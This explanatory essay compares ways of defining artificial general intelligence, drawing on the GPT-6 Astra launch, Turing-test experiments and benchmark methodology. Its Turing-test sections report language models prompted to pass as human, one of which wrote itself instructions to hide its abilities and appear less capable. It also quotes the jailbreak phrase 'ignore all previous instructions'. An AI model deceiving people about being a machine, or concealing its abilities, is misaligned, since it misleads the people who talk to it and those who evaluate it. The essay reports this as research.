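# Task-based, capability-based and autonomy-based definitions of artificial general intelligence

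## What it means to call a system AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad competence at or above a human level. People disagree about what "broad", "competence" and "human level" mean, and in September 2026 the disagreement became practical. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing to reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), published a week after the launch, pointed out that neither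 man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

According to The Free Press Journal in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang cited the pace of progress across OpenAI's models over four years and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra. Neither specifies what a generally intelligent machine would have to do. Hindustan Times noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the launch.

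People can check a claim that a system is AGI only if they have a working definition precise enough to tell which observations would show that the system meets it or fails it. The AGI Society lists proposed tests ranging from conversation with a human judge to a robot making coffee, and concludes that no empirical test is generally accepted.

### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production fully automated by advanced AI, would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each side would feel pressure to begin its build-up first. His definition fits that worry because it depends on whether machines could replace human brains in jobs such as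 running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. Whether the machines understand anything matters little to an officer estimating a rival's strength.

Gubrud's paper did not reach the people who later made the term common. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud only some years afterwards. Peter Voss, another early AGI researcher, recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together, an account retold in the blog post *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019). Both men date the choice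 to the early 2000s, and Voss describes the aim as a return to the original goal of AI.

Most of the field had by then turned to narrow AI, systems that do only one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the new term, AGI, as an attempt to return to broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, heard it as "a pejorative". In her view it split the field arbitrarily into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games, although some of the games research later helped advance machine intelligence.

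The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an older term, "strong AI", to which Goertzel had two objections. First, it implies that other AI is "weak", which is an odd description of a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue did. Second, philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis, named by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The term "AGI" avoided that question, at least at first.

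Goertzel also liked that the term echoed the g factor in psychology, the single underlying ability to which many psychologists attribute the tendency of people who do well on one set of mental tests to do well on others. But Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. If she is right, nobody can determine whether a machine is "generally" intelligent from a single number, and whoever writes a definition has to list the abilities that count. Goertzel himself conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

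### What a definition counts

Much of the disagreement between definitions of AGI is about what to assess. Hiring a bookkeeper illustrates the options. A task-based test would give the candidate a box of receipts and check the finished accounts. A capability-based test would measure arithmetic, memory and reasoning. An autonomy-based test would leave the candidate unsupervised for a month and then check the state of the office.

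Task-based definitions count the tasks or jobs that a system can do to a stated standard. Gubrud's definition is an early example, describing machines that could "replace human brains in tasks" across industry and war. The evidence that a system meets such a definition is finished work as good as what people deliver on the same jobs.

A capability-based definition defines AGI by underlying mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning or learning new skills. *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, in Live Science, describes AGI in passing as AI that "can learn and reason like humans". The evidence for AGI under this kind of definition is a system's scores on tests of each ability, preferably on problems it has not met in training. Unfamiliar problems matter because, as Mitchell told Scientific American, popular tests such as the bar exam don't distinguish a system that repeats its training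 data from one that can learn flexibly. A machine that matches a lawyer's exam score may therefore be unable to do the work that a person with that score could do.

Autonomy-based definitions require a system to pursue goals over time with little or no human direction. The requirement often appears as one clause of a longer definition. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Business Standard finds such a clause in the Charter, OpenAI's statement of its principles, and explains it as the ability to work "without a human directing every action". Someone who uses such a definition would want records of long runs without human intervention, including the system's mistakes and whether it recovered from them.

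A system can do well by one criterion for AGI and poorly by another. A program that prepared flawless tax returns, but needed a clerk to approve each line before it went on to the next, would perform the task with almost no autonomy. Another program might sort invoices unattended for a month but be unable to learn a simple card game.

These families help sort definitions, but many definitions belong to more than one. For example, the full wording in OpenAI's Charter is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system would have to meet requirements for both autonomy and work performance.

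Researchers at Google DeepMind used a different classification in 2023, separating a system's breadth, narrow or general, from its level of performance, which they graded in six steps from "No AI" to "Superhuman". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, explains why a system can rank high on one dimension and low on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, because users could ask them almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Someone who also requires a high level of performance will date its arrival later or deny that it has arrived. Breadth and performance describe a system well, but sorting definitions by what they measure is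 more useful for judging a claim, because that determines which test to run.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

An AI system's test score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the result that people get on the same problems. For ARC-AGI-3, this baseline includes the number of moves. The AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

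Whether a system counts as "human-level" depends on the comparison group, the people whose performance sets the baseline. Depending on the definition, these may be median adults, well-educated adults or professionals. A system could draft contracts better than the median adult but worse than any competent lawyer, in which case it would be human-level at that task compared with median adults but not compared with lawyers.

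The harness is the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and a way to act. ARC Prize's standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in that harness and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The model was the same in both tests, as Business Standard stresses, so anyone who quotes either score has to say which harness produced it. The second harness may be closer to the conditions a person works under, since human testers remember what they have just tried.

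An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. Asked to find a restaurant, for example, an agent might try one, find it full and book another, instead of only listing options. In a video demonstration that Fried describes, Astra behaved more like an agent, formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

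A system has a jagged profile when it scores very high on some abilities and very low on others. Astra's results look jagged. Live Science lists figures from OpenAI that include 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multistep business workflows across several applications. But the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. Without a human baseline for each, 41.4% might be a poor result or a good one, and the gap between the scores could come from the problems as easily as from the system.

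### The steps of judging a claim

Suppose a company says its new model meets the description of AGI in Live Science, AI that "can learn and reason like humans". Assessing that claim starts with what the definition covers, which is two mental abilities, learning and reasoning, with no mention of paid work or independence from human direction.

The next step is to settle what the wording leaves open: which humans are the comparison group, what the system should learn and how quickly, what score it must reach (the threshold), and how its separate scores combine into one verdict (the aggregation rule). If the rule is an average, strong reasoning can make up for poor learning, but if the lowest score decides, a system with a jagged profile will fail. Even careful work can leave such gaps. Scientific American observed that the DeepMind researchers had not specified which tasks to use, how many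 of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. It is best to make these choices before anyone sees the results, since a person who knows the scores can pick a threshold to get the verdict they want.

It makes sense to test a system only after choosing a definition of AGI, and the test should be the kind that definition calls for. If a model did office work unattended for a month, that would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence of how fast the model learns an unfamiliar skill.

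The last step is to compare the result with those that other definitions give for the same system. This often shows why people disagree. Two people may accept every score and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, either because they count different things or because they filled a gap in the definition differently. For example, one may compare the system with professionals and the other with median adults. The imitation game, which Alan Turing described in 1950, is an early proposal concrete enough to assess with these steps.

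## The Turing test, the first working definition

The mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would have required definitions of "machine" and "think", and if those came from common usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter. He thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a parlour game.

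A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Typing keeps the machine's looks and voice out of the test, but the interrogator can still probe almost everything else by asking about any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it could never write poetry. The interrogator also sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. A person could easily make the same mistake, so it wouldn't count against the machine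 in this game.

Turing allowed only digital computers to play the machine's part in the imitation game. With the right program and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can mimic any other digital computer, so he asked whether some imaginable computer would do well. The answer could be yes even if every machine that existed in 1950 would have failed.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes of questions, would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time. Later readers often turned this into a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes the usual version, in which a machine passes if no more than 66.7% to 70% of human testers identify it. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure is part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion. The criterion has no fixed number,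 because it depends on how often interrogators confuse the man and the woman in the original game. If they did so in 40% of games, the machine would have to fool them in 40% too.

Turing may never have meant anyone to run the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) observes that he presented several variants of the game, and takes this as a sign that it was an illustration within a longer argument. In most of that argument, Turing answers objections to machine intelligence and sketches how to build machines that learn. People ran the test anyway, and had to supply the details he left out.

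### Chatbots and contests

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, was the first program that people saw as a candidate for passing the Turing test. It followed simple rules, many of which turned the user's words into questions. In 1966, Weizenbaum described his experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test", according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, but he objected to people who treated the program as a serious contender.

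Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, turned the Turing test into an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, in 1991. Judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people, and the most humanlike program won a small award even if it fooled no one. Loebner also set aside larger sums for a program that judges could not tell from a person, but no program ever won them.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test by convincing 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an innocent explanation for its odd English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers took their pass mark from Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. These judges were right 67% of the time, and the program would have failed if it had fooled two fewer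 of them. Few researchers considered the result a milestone. Fooling a third of a small panel is weak evidence, especially when the character provides an excuse for the program's mistakes.

### The three-party experiments

Better evidence came with large language models. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a series of controlled experiments, the first of which had appeared in a 2025 preprint. As in most modern versions of the test, interrogators had to say which of two witnesses was a person and which was a machine. They chatted with both at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes before choosing. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, and analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages.

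The game is harder for the machine when both witnesses are present, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In an earlier two-party study, where people talked to a single partner and judged whether it was human, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt passed as human 77% of the time. Jones and Bergen note that in three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

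Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta with two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied recent news and facts about the study. The "persona" prompt also told it to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o with the short prompt and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, served as baselines. ELIZA was included to detect careless judging, since the judgments of interrogators who could not distinguish it from a human would reveal little about GPT-4.5.

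With the persona prompt, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games, and LLaMa in 56%. Without the persona both fell below 40%, and GPT-4o, at 21%, did no better than ELIZA, at 23%. So the same model can win or lose depending on a page of instructions. Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt doesn't spoil the result, because every AI system needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems fair if the question is whether the *system* passed, but it is less convincing as evidence of what the model can work out for itself, and they concede that the models could not easily infer what would look human.

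Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games fixed at 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, moved the test from an American setting to Finland and let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt. They preregistered a prediction that it would fail in Finnish, because the language has less training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. Of the 36 judges' final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Trust in slang caused many of the errors. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgements were correct.

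The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but they were probably not a much stricter test than the 15-minute American games. Every participant was questioning one person while answering another, and judges asked about five questions each on average. Interrogators in the American games had roughly twice as many turns. Segersven and Henttonen also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length would not give the model away, and they say they don't know how much this helped.

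### One set of results, several verdicts

Whether a system passes depends on the rule used, and Turing did not supply one. The table applies two rules to the counts Jones and Bergen report, combining their two five-minute groups. The first treats Turing's forecast as a pass mark, so the machine must win at least 30% of its games. Under the second, a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance, allowing for statistical error.

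| System | Games won | Turing's forecast as pass mark | Chance-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five minutes** | | | |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 185 of 254 (72.8%) | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, persona | 139 of 247 (56.3%) | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, no persona | 47 of 123 (38.2%) | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 50 of 141 (35.5%) | Pass | Fail |
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 (23.3%) | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 27 of 125 (21.6%) | Fail | Fail |
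| **Fifteen minutes** | | | |
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 (59.3%) | Pass | Pass |
| LLaMa, persona | 84 of 151 (55.6%) | Pass | Pass |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 (16.8%) | Fail | Fail |

Whether the two models without a persona pass depends on both the rule and the group of participants. Among the undergraduates alone, they won 26% and 28% of games and failed under both rules, while among the Prolific workers they won 47% and 42% and passed under both. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have done better because they shared a campus and its slang with the human witness.

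Turing's 30% threshold is too low for a definition of human-level intelligence. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific workers, and two more wins would have put it above 30%.

The chance-level rule has a different weakness because it counts a failure to find a difference as a pass. Inattentive judges and small samples therefore make a pass more likely. The American studies had ELIZA as a check and hundreds of games, while the Finnish study had no such check and only 36 final verdicts. With so few verdicts, the model would still have passed if judges had been right in 23 of the 36 games (64%).

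If passing means that nobody can tell the machine from a person, then GPT-4.5 arguably failed by winning too often, since a 73% win rate is a detectable difference. Jones and Bergen consider this objection and reject it because people also vary in how human they seem, and a machine could seem more human than most of the people it is compared with. Their answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the test measures indistinguishability.

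Expert interrogators could reverse the passes. If specialists identified GPT-5 in 75% of games, for example, rather than the 41% that the Prolific workers managed, it would fail under both rules with no change in the machine. Jones and Bergen leave tests with experts to future work, and their data offer only limited evidence about the outcome. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were no more accurate. Those who typed nonsense or used a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, though few tried it. An adversarial version of the test, with interrogators who practise such tricks and get feedback, would probably be much harder, but how much harder won't be known until someone runs one.

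The same goes for a two-hour limit, which some forecasting questions about AGI specify. LLaMa's win rate against Prolific workers was 65% in five minutes and 56% in fifteen. A drop is expected with more time, but this one is small enough to be due to chance, and extrapolating from it to two hours would be rash. Small panels of judges also make the result depend more on luck. If a machine must fool two judges out of three, one that fools 30% of people passes about a fifth of the time, and one that fools 59% fails more than a third of the time.

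### Could a machine pass without being intelligent?

John Searle, the philosopher whose phrase "strong AI" Goertzel wanted to avoid, thought a perfect score on the Turing test would prove nothing about understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) set out the argument now known as the Chinese room. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back the characters they prescribe. With good enough rules, his replies would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would still not understand any Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

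The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rules and the paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. A defender can respond that the memorised system might understand even though Searle does not, and at this point both sides rely mostly on intuition. The other minds reply is closer to Turing's view. It holds that we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, so it would be inconsistent to deny understanding to a machine that says and does the same.

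Searle's Chinese room argument matters less for AGI than its fame suggests. If the room drafted sound contracts, a client could sign them, and that would be enough for a job-based definition such as Gubrud's. The argument does apply to definitions that require understanding itself, because no test score would be enough to satisfy them.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) raised a problem that also applies to competence. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, all written in advance by its programmers. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any test of that length, but any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami,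 in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge has a million sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10^24 possible conversations of four turns, which is about what the five-minute games allowed. The eleven turns of a 15-minute game give 10^66, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Live questioning is therefore a decent defence against memorised answers. This doesn't refute Block, who needed only a possible machine to show that passing and intelligence are different things. A fixed benchmark is much more exposed to memorisation because its questions can turn up in a system's training data, and Jones and Bergen give this as a reason to keep using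 the Turing test alongside benchmarks.

The objection that has held up best comes from the cognitive scientist Robert French, who argued in 1990 that the test detects humanness instead of intelligence. He imagined islanders who know of no flying thing except the seagull, and who say an object can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats would fail this test even though they fly. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the same objection about computers and adds that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour, since quick and correct arithmetic reveals that the respondent is a machine.

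Turing anticipated this objection and called it very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Passing would still be impressive, even though failing would prove little. This reply works only if passing takes intelligence, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Some of their most accurate verdicts were about witnesses who lacked knowledge that any AI would have. In Finland, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote itself a prompt stating that the aim was not to seem intelligent, and recommending forgetting details and avoiding balanced argument. These systems had to hide abilities to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as one of humanlikeness.

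French also predicted that a judge could always unmask a machine that had not lived a human life by asking about the loose associations people pick up from experience, such as how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. This prediction has held up less well than his main point. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked in the American games, probably because so much of the text models train on describes things like love and weather. But the prediction has some support from an earlier test among rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

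They conclude that passing the test shows that a model can be a credible member of a particular social world, and that the same model may be recognized as a machine in another. They also think that Searle's and Block's followers underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. Both claims seem right. Passing the test is evidence of skill with language and social expectations, but weak evidence of the breadth that "general" suggests, since most judges never test for it.

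### What later definitions kept

Task-based definitions kept Turing's decision to judge by output. An employer who wants a set of accounts need not settle whether the bookkeeper understands them. But these definitions dropped the requirement that the machine pass as human. In the imitation game, an answer that is too fast or too good gives the machine away, while in paid work speed and quality are advantages. A task-based test therefore compares the quality of the work, regardless of whether it looks human.

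Capability-based definitions kept the Turing test's open-ended questioning. Turing thought that question and answer could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions, which involve a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem, test different abilities. But the interrogator chose the questions and gave a single verdict on all the answers. Capability-based tests score each ability separately, so poor arithmetic is visible even when a system converses well.

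Autonomy-based definitions respond to the Turing test's failure to check whether a machine can act on its own. Turing's witnesses may brag as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The machine only waits for questions and answers them, so one that could describe perfectly how to book a tennis court would do as well as one that could book it. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) extends the format to systems that act, and Mustafa Suleyman's "modern Turing test" replaces the conversation with an instruction to make money.

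## Reading a definition before testing it

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes Suleyman's test, in which a system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. A bank statement would show whether the system had succeeded, although the wording leaves open how much help people may give it.

Most sentences about AGI specify far less. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) examines the phrase "human-level intelligence" and finds no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. It concludes that the phrase cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That may be right for a mathematician, but someone judging a claim can still choose a set of tasks, a way of combining scores and a budget, and write them down. People can then test the claim under that reading, though it is only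 one reading of the phrase.

### What the definition counts

The first step is to identify what the definition requires a system to do or have. Expert surveys have used the wording "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes. This definition is task-based because the requirement is doing jobs. Murray Shanahan's definition, AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", is easier to misread because it mentions tasks but requires the ability to learn them. A long list of things the system could already do on the day of its release would therefore be poor evidence that it meets the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) states that it concerns human-level AI and not economically valuable AI, so a company's savings on wages would not count for or against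 a system.

OpenAI's Charter requires a system to combine autonomy with strong performance at work, so evidence for both should come from the same runs. Otherwise, a claimant could show each on a different occasion, with excellent work under supervision and long unsupervised runs on easy chores.

### Seven settings

Once it is clear what counts, there are still seven settings to identify: the comparison group, the range of tasks or abilities, the threshold, the aggregation rule, the tools and help allowed, the cost and time allowed, and whether physical work counts. Definitions often leave them unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least which humans, which tasks and what conditions.

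Definitions differ in which people they compare a system with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This sample is meant to capture both the range of human ability and the knowledge people usually gain from schooling and adult life. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

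The choice of comparison group can matter more than the score. Suppose that 2% of adults can program. A system that outperforms only the weakest tenth of programmers still outperforms 98.2% of all adults, because the rest can't program. If the definition doesn't name a group, a company can truthfully announce that its system programs better than 98% of adults, even though 90% of programmers are better than the system.

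**Range of tasks or abilities.** A fixed list lets different people repeat the same test, but developers can train for it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting a definition based on breadth without having what the definition was meant to capture. An open list, which testers keep adding to, guards against this better, but it can never be finished. If there is no list, the claimant chooses the tasks. Even an honest claimant has to decide whether sonnets, limericks and haiku are three tasks or one, and someone who divides the system's strong areas finely enough can reach "most tasks" without improving the system.

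**Threshold.** Common choices are the median of the comparison group, its top 10% or 1%, or better than everyone. The median fits the ordinary meaning of "human-level", while a higher bar makes more sense if the worry is that AI will outperform experts. Beating everyone is hard to measure, though it sounds clearest, because the uncertainty around the best score in a sample is difficult to quantify, as Burnell and colleagues note.

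A threshold should also specify how often the system has to reach it, because the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, especially a long one. Without such a rule, a claimant can run the test ten times and publish only the best attempt.

A definition's **aggregation rule** can average the scores, use the lowest, or require a pass on some share of the tasks. One argument for using the lowest score is that a serious weakness in one ability probably leaves a system unable to do some things that most people can do. But people have weaknesses too and are still considered generally intelligent. Requiring a share of the tasks is a compromise, but definitions usually describe that share as "most", which could mean 51% or 95%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that OpenAI's Charter specifies neither the share nor which tasks qualify.

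**Tools and help.** Testers can examine a bare model or the whole system with its tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer the whole system because companies often don't disclose its parts and because a bare model doesn't behave like the product people use. They admit that a better harness then makes a model count as more intelligent, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues say the human participants should at least have the same tools.

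The effect can be large. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rises from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public tasks when it can keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a setting left open misled people when Astra came out. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, still a large improvement.

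**Cost and time.** A test with no spending limit shows what is possible, while a limit near a person's wage shows whether anyone would use the system for the job. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* criticizes definitions based on breadth for counting outputs but not costs, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report a similar gap in existing evaluations of agents. A claimant can use this gap to buy a high score with computing power that no customer would pay for. But higher scores don't always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 and its higher one $19,000.

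Time can matter as much as money. A self-driving car that identifies a hazard correctly but too late has failed, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed for every ability. According to Business Standard, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while its predecessor took 75. Their scores, 72.6% and 65.7%, don't reflect the difference in time.

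Definitions that use the word "cognitive" usually exclude **physical work**. Morris and colleagues favour the exclusion because they think physical skills make a system more general but should not be required, and because robotics was behind the rest of AI when they wrote. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition limited to cognitive tasks is not really general, since it leaves out abilities such as locomotion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, would include some physical work. One of his five proposed tests for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

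A definition that uses the word "work" without qualification leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so a literal reading of OpenAI's Charter includes them. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intends this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Unless the definition specifies which work counts, someone claiming to have built AGI can count only office work and still speak of "most economically valuable work".

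### A definition that declares most of its settings

"Levels of AGI" is useful here because it states what many definitions leave the reader to infer. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, which rules out requiring consciousness or humanlike thinking. It should cover both generality and performance, because a system that attempts everything unreliably isn't good enough. It should include cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.

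The fourth principle is that a system counts if it can do a job, even if the law or public opinion keeps it from being used. A definition that requires workers to have been replaced fails this principle. The fifth is to test systems on realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score than standard benchmarks. The last is to define stages toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

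Morris and colleagues used these principles to build their grid of performance against generality. The table lists each row's requirement and some of their examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
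| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

An earlier version of the paper called Level 4 "Virtuoso". Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. The researchers estimated that the language models of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The models therefore counted as "Emerging AGI". No system had yet reached "Competent AGI", the level that the researchers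 thought best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

Those placements describe the models of September 2023. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 suggests that mathematics is no longer an obvious weakness, but a few benchmarks don't justify moving Astra up the grid. Morris and colleagues called their placements approximate and said that an unambiguous one would need a standard set of tasks. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still considered the existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

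The paper fixes three of the seven settings: the comparison group, the threshold and the exclusion of physical work. It describes the range of tasks without listing them. It says that the choice of tools may depend on the task, and that testers should perhaps compare a self-driving car, for example, with a driver who has modern safety aids. It sets no limit on cost or time.

The aggregation rule is the weakest part. The researchers expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, and they don't give a number. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. These two rules can conflict. A system that passed 95% of a large benchmark would qualify under the first rule, but a critic could use the remaining 5% to disqualify it under the second.

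"Competent AGI" is also harder to reach than it sounds. Each task has its own comparison group, so a system has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting, and so on for most cognitive tasks. Probably no living person could do this. The standard makes sense for judging whether AI could replace skilled workers, but it is an odd test of whether a machine is as generally intelligent as one person.

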